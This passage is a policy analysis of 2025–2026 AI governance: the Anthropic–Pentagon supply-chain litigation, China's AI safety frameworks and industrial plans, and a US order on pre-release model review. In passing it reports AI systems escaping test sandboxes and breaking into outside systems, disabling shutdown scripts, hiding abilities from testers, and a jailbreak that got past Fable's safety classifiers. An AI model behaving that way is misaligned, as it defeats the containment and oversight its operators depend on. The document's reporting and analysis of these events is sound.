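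Lin relied largely on what officials had written to assess motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Government lawyers replied that officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, and that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went beyond his legal powers.

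Lin rejected the technical case as well. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

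Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. On the First Amendment, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

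The ruling depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier had to intend harm. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, reports that the majority avoided this requirement by taking "manipulate" to mean only skilful control and "deny" to mean only declining to allow something, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

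Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception, and that a company openly enforcing its contract was not committing one. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor that can enforce a restriction a security risk as soon as the Pentagon finds the restriction unreasonable.

The laws differ, since it is harder to call an American company "an adversary" than "any person". But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin mentioned one occasion when Claude refused government requests. It happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. She traced the dispute about the overseas operation to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon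 he had no objection to the use.

Lin is more convincing on the facts, because the government could not show that Anthropic had ever interfered with a military task. Her finding on motive is less secure. Amodei's public statement of 26 February both criticised the government and refused its terms, so the timing of the punishment does not show which of the two prompted it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the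 court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and those of its suppliers.

### Who should set the limits?

Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the Pentagon's position that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses.

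Even harmless company limits raise a further concern. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a company that decides how an army may use it will hold a great deal of political power. The next company to set such limits might have worse values than Anthropic, or forbid a use that the country badly needs.

In reply, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier that states its terms openly and offers to leave if the customer rejects them does not control the armed forces. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, which mattered for whether the model could safely control weapons.

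The term "lawful use" also covers more than it seems to. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Agencies can buy Americans' personal data from data brokers, often without a warrant, and AI could combine that data into detailed profiles of millions of people. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore leaves most decisions about use to the executive branch, which also interprets the law, often in secret.

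The democratic argument is good, but it supports a decision by Congress more than it supports what Hegseth did. Congress had not debated and approved these uses. Officials in one department removed a safeguard, did not replace it with a public rule, and tried to ruin the company that had insisted on it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would leave the public knowing less about what the government asks for.

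This is some of the clearest evidence so far for the state-security expectation, because the safeguard restricted the state itself. Competition with China explains the refusal less well. Hegseth cited a race to justify speed, but a ban on uses the Pentagon said it did not want would hardly have slowed it down. But the evidence comes from one administration and one unusually personal quarrel. The Pentagon bought Claude with both limits in place under Biden and kept it on those terms for most of Trump's first year.

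### Misuse, misalignment and obedience

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was mainly about use, meaning what people tell an AI system to do. Its limit on weapons was also about reliability, because a model might misidentify a target even if everyone involved had good intentions. Neither limit was meant to prevent loss of control to a misaligned system, one that pursues something its operators did not want. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a model that deceived its operators.

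The Pentagon has its own reasons to care about misalignment, because commanders need weapons that follow orders. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors and might "drift" as Anthropic added new data. Researchers who worry about loss of control look for similar faults. But Michael attributed the danger to Anthropic's hostility, and his remedy was to change supplier. Changing supplier does little about unintended faults, because the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI are black boxes too. Better testing and interpretability research, which Trump's advisers had recommended in July 2025, would address the problem more directly.

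The appeals ruling may give companies that want military customers a reason to build models that refuse less. Companies train models to refuse seriously harmful requests, and the majority treated such restrictions as part of the security risk. A model that refuses less would be more predictable for a commander, but also more useful to an official with illegal aims, whom a human subordinate might have disobeyed. This is relevant to Rendall and colleagues' concern about a would-be dictator at home, who would need AI that follows orders without objecting.

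### What China and Britain buy

Chinese military purchases are harder to study, but the armed forces publish some of their tenders and contract awards. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Its purchases included tools for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

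A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes still led, but newer private companies and civilian universities also won many contracts. Both studies leave out secret purchases and count many kinds of AI, so neither shows how much the Chinese military spends on frontier models.

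Most of these contracts also predate January 2025, when DeepSeek became widely known. Reuters later found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The models are open-weight, so the armed forces can download and alter them without a contract or the company's knowledge. A usage policy like Anthropic's would therefore have little effect, even if DeepSeek wanted one. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

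No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused a military request. That may mean the companies don't object, or that they can't safely object in public. The procurement notices describe what the Chinese military wants to buy and include little about the limits on its use, so they don't show whether it tests its models more or less carefully than the Pentagon does.

British defence agreements are smaller, and the largest are not for frontier models. In September 2025 Google won a £400 million Ministry of Defence contract for secure cloud services. The same month the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that could be worth up to £750 million over five years, and in December it gave Palantir a £240 million contract without a competition. Palantir's software can run frontier models, but other companies make them. The British government's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI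 are non-binding memoranda of understanding. They deal mainly with public services and the economy, although ministers listed defence among the areas where OpenAI's models might help.

In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and in November 2024 it issued detailed rules on who is responsible for the safety of military AI. A government that publishes its own limits does more to satisfy the democratic argument than one that only removes a supplier's limits. But a minister could change these policies without a vote in Parliament, and Britain has not had to choose publicly between such a limit and a frontier model that its armed forces badly wanted.

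## China, 2025 to 2026: loss-of-control warnings and industrial expansion

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told them to push ahead with AI research, industry and applications. Zhang and colleagues report that he also called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe and controllable. Officials have since acted on both instructions, but unevenly. Their warnings about losing control of AI have become more specific and now come from very senior people, while the numerical targets and most of the money are for expansion.

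### Which safety measures bind anyone

A speech by Xi sets priorities for ministries, and officials who ignore it risk their careers, but it is not law. Regulators may turn it into guidance, technical standards and eventually binding rules. On loss of control, they had mostly not gone beyond guidance by the end of November 2026.

| Date | Measure or statement | Whom it binds | How officials enforce it |
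|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Party and state officials | Party discipline, with no penalties for companies |
| July 2025 | Company commitments updated under the China AI Safety and Development Association | Nobody | They don't |
| September 2025 | Second AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Regulators can measure companies against it |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state, in the passage on AI | Fines cover other cybersecurity duties |
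| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers, with less force than a law | Probably through other rules |
| July 2026 | Xi's statement on human control | Party and state officials | Party discipline |
| 13 September 2026 | State security minister's essay | Nobody | The ministry has wide powers under other laws |
| 14 September 2026 | Third AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | Self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators |
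| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion | Nobody | They don't |

The rules that bind companies are still mainly the 2023 content rules, which require a security assessment and registration before a chatbot's public launch. A national standard from April 2025 gives detailed criteria for the assessment and lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. None of the groups is about loss of control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security failures, although they think officials could extend the same regulatory tools to catastrophic risks.

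The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but it is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks with no legal right to examine a company's model. It is best known for representing China in discussions abroad and bringing Chinese companies together.

More detailed proposals came from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approached a yellow line would add precautions and oversight. If the model crossed a red line, the developer might have to restrict its release or stop developing it. The main Chinese company pledges lack thresholds of this kind. The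 two organizations offered the framework as an example, so companies are free to ignore it.

Officials also began to plan for an AI emergency. Two months before the Politburo session, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued non-binding guidance on how providers of generative AI should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents. The guidance sets out four levels of severity and covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

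The same month, TC260 revised its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 edition had already described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. The Straits Times reports that the new edition added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to that scenario, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the principle concerned risks to human survival. Neither the revision nor the commentary required Chinese companies to do anything differently.

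The Cybersecurity Law is binding and carries fines, and the legislature's amendments to it took effect in January 2026. However, the new passage on AI commits the government to support AI research and computing and to strengthen risk monitoring and oversight, without giving developers any specific duty. It serves mainly as a legal basis for later rules. Chinese diplomats told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that Beijing was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

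Chinese institutes have the skills to test for at least some of the dangers. In November 2025 the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often a non-professional could get a model to produce complete attack code. British and American government testers look for much the same thing.

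### From chatbots to agents

The guidelines of May 2026 were more practical than either framework. An AI agent can carry out a long task with little supervision, so a mistake may do damage before anyone notices. China's internet regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at spotting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In China, a guideline ranks below a law or formal measure, so officials would probably have to rely on another rule to punish a developer.

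Two months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Zhong (2026) compared the agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong called loss of control a real risk and accused Washington of paying too little attention to safety. But Zhong criticised the European Union for hindering innovation with overly strict regulation, and argued that countries should develop AI and govern it at the same time. Xi had taken a similar position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, saying AI should "always remain under human control".

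TC260 published its third framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. The framework says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, with models improving themselves, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee or control. It cites models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke into outside systems to get a better score. It also calls for work on common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. The examples closely match the concerns of Western safety researchers, so TC260 had evidently followed the research.

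The same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It is not mandatory, as the interviewer noted in Chinese Press's *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026), a transcript from state television. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, replied that regulators could still measure companies against it. That could make it more influential than an ordinary voluntary code, because a Chinese company needs regulators' approval for its next product. But measuring companies this way depends on good testing, and in China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), an official from the internet regulator's technical centre admitted that China still lacked routine professional tests of safety guardrails, backdoors in open-source components and contaminated training data.

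*Qiushi* went further on 16 November, when it published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership thinks, so the article makes the subject safer for them to raise. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may reflect the journal's own view more than any change of policy.

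### Adoption targets, money and chips

China's industrial plans contain the numbers that its safety documents mostly lack. In August 2025 the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. It has six areas:

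- science and technology, including automated research and engineering;
- industry, from farming and factories to new companies built around AI;
- consumer goods, such as intelligent cars, phones and robots;
- public welfare, including schools, medicine and care for the elderly;
- government, including policing and disaster response;
- international cooperation, including help for poorer countries.

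By mid-2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications, according to Cowhig. The plan's targets cover AI agents, which regulators singled out in May 2026 as prone to "operational loss of control". Local officials often compete to meet Beijing's targets, and they have a percentage to reach for adoption but no such figure for how reliably people can stop an agent. The two policies are compatible if the safeguards work, but if they don't, officials trying to meet the adoption deadline have a reason to ignore the failures.

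The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, extends AI Plus. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei explained how China could carry it out. His article appears in *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026). Yang listed China's strengths as plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base, large amounts of data and a political system that can concentrate resources on a few goals. He also acknowledged that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, that foreign companies dominate the main software tools, and that Chinese researchers are better at improving existing approaches than at inventing new ones. He wrote that China is often in the awkward position of catching up.

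The state has put large sums behind the effort. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in May 2024 and an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. In March 2025 it announced a venture fund that would try to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. Some provinces have also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The government is not known to have put anything comparable into safety. The biggest American technology companies together invest more in a single year than the three Chinese funds are meant to raise in total, so the size of these funds does not by itself suggest a crash programme to build the most powerful AI.

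### Who is responsible for an open model?

Chinese developers are the main source of powerful open-weight models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, and users can then retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

TC260's drafters acknowledge these problems. They also criticise closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them or change their safeguards. The criticism has some merit. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it found restricted American models less useful for the forensic work than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Openness can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, but nobody can take a model back from an attacker, while a defender with a bad model can wait for a better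 one.

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October, Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse.

Removing material from the training data suits open models better than teaching them to refuse, because users cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. Users can still add the material through further training, but that takes more effort and skill. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

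Moonshot made this choice itself, and no Chinese rule is known to have required it. It is a costly signal from a company, since a model that knows less about hacking is less useful to customers who do security work, though Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers after the August incident. Moonshot's choice is weak evidence about the Chinese state. The third framework prohibits certain actions by people who download open models, but it isn't binding, and Chinese regulators could hardly enforce it against a user abroad.

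Beijing has good strategic reasons to favour open release. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that analysts see it partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards. Open release also lets a country with fewer chips reach foreign users without running all their requests in its own data centres. A government mainly worried about misuse might at least require companies to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. China has the administrative machinery for such a rule, though it would cause some delay and perhaps reduce China's influence abroad.

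### Beijing rejects a slowdown and offers its own forum

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and the heads of several other American companies supported him. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Chinese officials saw the calls as an attempt to hold their country back. The *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, accused Anthropic of Cold War tactics.

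In Gan's two-country model, a follower benefits when the leader stops, so a purely opportunistic China might have encouraged American companies to slow down at once. The proposal's terms may explain why it didn't. InternetUA's *AI Threatens China's Security* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Amodei wanted closer coordination among companies, the American government and other democracies. China was not in that group and had reason to expect that an American slowdown would come with tighter limits on its own access to chips. Its rejection of this proposal is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a mutual slowdown on equal terms.

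Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development, while warning that AI threatened China's own political, economic and social stability (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The official position is that better governance will make rapid development safe. This approach works if officials can manage risks as they appear, but it is poorly suited to the self-accelerating AI described in TC260's own framework, because people might not have time to react.

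In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an alternative forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has since founded it, and at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in September 2026 Xi invited the other members to join. He also proposed a community to develop open-source AI. In the third framework, TC260 treats the organisation as an authoritative venue for aligning countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. In September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to a China-led AI bloc.

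Such a body could help with safety if its members agreed on tests or reported accidents to one another. So far Beijing has promoted it mainly as a way to share AI with countries that lack it. Many governments want that, and may care more about affordable models than about the risk of losing control of future ones. The organisation also gives China a forum where it doesn't have to accept rules that Washington helped to write. But without the United States, its members could not set limits on most frontier AI companies.

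### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. AI Plus supports this view, because it mostly concerns the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices. So does Yang's article, which describes AI as a tool of production and denies that it is a new kind of mind. Yang also thinks that global competition is moving from ever-larger models towards practical applications, where China has the advantage. The editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with Chinese leaders' apparent preference for adopting AI for specific uses.

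DeepSeek has long described artificial general intelligence as its goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a step towards superintelligence. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), which summarises an NBC News article, Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence challenges the common belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The LessWrong post that collects these remarks gives its author's impression that Chinese companies now take general intelligence seriously but not yet superintelligence.

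Company ambitions are hard to separate from state policy in China, though they aren't the same. The state finances and regulates AI companies and can stop projects it dislikes, but it evidently hasn't stopped these projects. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, and Xi wants China to hold the initiative in both AI development and governance. These statements show a strong wish to compete, but not that the leadership has chosen superintelligence as the goal.

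The shortage of chips gives the Chinese government every reason to concentrate on adoption rather than on training the largest models, whatever it would prefer. If Chinese companies obtained many more chips, the country might start to look more like the United States, or it might use the chips to serve more customers. Rendall and colleagues are probably right about Chinese state policy so far, but that policy is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it had enough chips to lead.

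If China is not yet racing, American leaders have more room for caution than they tend to assume. They have less room if Chinese companies are closer to self-improving AI than the Chinese government's plans suggest, and a slowdown that left China out would then be riskier.

### Concern, control or diplomacy

The case that China's concern is sincere is stronger than many Western readers might expect. Chinese officials have raised loss of control repeatedly since 2024, in increasing detail. They have often done so for a domestic audience, including in a Politburo session and an emergency plan, which suggests they were not mainly trying to impress foreigners. Researchers close to the state have also made specific proposals. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group co-led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and Seán Ó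 hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the institute that had tested code-writing models. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* calls for tests for dangerous abilities before release, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut a system down. The report does not represent the position of any country or company, but the conference is a China-based body with close ties to the internet regulator.

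Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 gives more support to the view that Beijing mainly wants to protect Party control. Chen, who runs China's main civilian intelligence and secret police agency, listed six risks from AI and put the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first. He worried that hostile forces would use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. According to Martin's summary, his other points concern cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, automated decisions in social governance, and military operations. None of them is chiefly about an AI escaping its operators. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

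China's binding rules follow much the same order as Chen's priorities, though an intelligence chief might be expected to think about spies and subversion, and his priorities need not be Xi's. China made companies screen chatbots for political content in 2023, but by 2026 its warnings about catastrophe had not led to a comparable test. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the AI race in China is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. On that view, the Party would fear an AI that nobody could control but have much less reason to worry about a very powerful one that obeyed it.

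The missing test also has an innocent explanation. Regulators know how to check a chatbot for banned content, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a future system will escape. Chinese models were also less capable than the best American ones, which made the danger seem more distant. That reason became weaker in 2026, after Kimi K3 got past a British sandbox and Chinese regulators described models that deceived their testers.

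Diplomacy clearly shaped some of China's positions on AI safety. A country that is behind in AI gains from open models, equal access to technology and a new international body in which it has more influence. TC260's framework, published in Chinese and English, lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. The *Qiushi* article appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, so it may have helped prepare Chinese officials for an agreement on AI. However, diplomacy doesn't easily explain why the Party would tell its own members that AI might threaten human survival while urging them to adopt it faster.

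Most plausibly, Chinese leaders worry about loss of control, but not enough to let it delay a strategic industry. They have slowed companies down to protect political control, but have not yet done so to reduce catastrophic risk. They could start fairly easily with the registration system. Regulators could add tests for hacking, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown to the checks companies must already pass, and refuse to register models that fail. They could also apply those tests to open-weight models before developers publish them, and to models that companies use only internally, which the 2023 rules exempt.

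## 2026: the United States begins reviewing models before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

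Defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. No rule required the company to hold the model back. By July, however, American officials were influencing who could use the newest models and when, even though the president had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office.

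### Why Mythos changed policy

Trump's officials had said in 2025 that they cared about "demonstrable" risks. Mythos demonstrated such a risk by reporting software flaws that software makers could check, and government networks run on much of the same software as everyone else's. Officials could therefore change their policy without revising their views on loss of control.

Officials began with informal pressure, which gave them a say in who could use a frontier model before they had written any rule about it. In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing whether the Pentagon should have to test models used by federal, state and local governments. When Anthropic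 wanted to offer Mythos to about 70 more organisations, the White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it started. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else,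 and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

That fits the rivalry expectation almost exactly, but the effect was smaller than it first appeared, because fear of losing the lead shortened the review without stopping it. On 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days for the review, down from 90 in the draft. Sacks dropped his opposition after this change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The leaked draft had already made the review voluntary, put the NSA in charge of the threshold and ruled out licensing, so little else of importance seems to have changed.

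A shorter window could make testing less thorough, but it would also leave officials with fewer models to review at once. Companies had recently released six models in three months. If all of them had qualified for review, officials at that pace would have been reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

Trump's coalition was divided on whether safety rules threatened American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

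### How Order 14409 works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. They also determine the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
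2. A developer can ask whether a model that it is still building will qualify. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House advisers.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

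Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no deadline for the NSA's decision or for choosing the partners, so the whole process could take much longer than a month. He also did not say what would happen if the reviewers found a serious danger. The Brennan Center points out that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might then face legal and financial retaliation.

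Most of the order is about defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their networks and to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures protect the public as well as the state, so the state-security expectation explains only part of the order.

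The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a capability benchmark is a better basis for oversight than Biden's 2023 order. There is a good argument for this, because Biden's threshold counted only training computation, while a hacking test could catch a small but dangerous model. But developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross a compute threshold, which they cannot do with a secret benchmark. Scores on hacking tests also depend on how testers run the tests, as the American and British institutes found in 2024.

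CAISI had the most publicly visible experience of testing unreleased models, but the order gave it no leading role. In June the White House, citing national security, also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). CAISI could continue testing, but outsiders would find it harder to judge the quality of its tests.

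### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on defensive security.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, abroad or in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail.

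The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. The company argued that the Amazon researchers had only got responses to requests within this margin and had not reached any of the model's truly dangerous abilities.

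Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but rivals and officials could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, switching off Fable did little to keep the technique from a foreign government, which could have used a Chinese model.

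However, a jailbreak that yields something trivial may help someone find a worse one later. The government may also have had unpublished evidence. A short suspension while experts examined the report would have been reasonable, but it is harder to see why the order had to cover Mythos, which was already available only to selected defenders.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

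The settlement gave officials continuing influence. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to models that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

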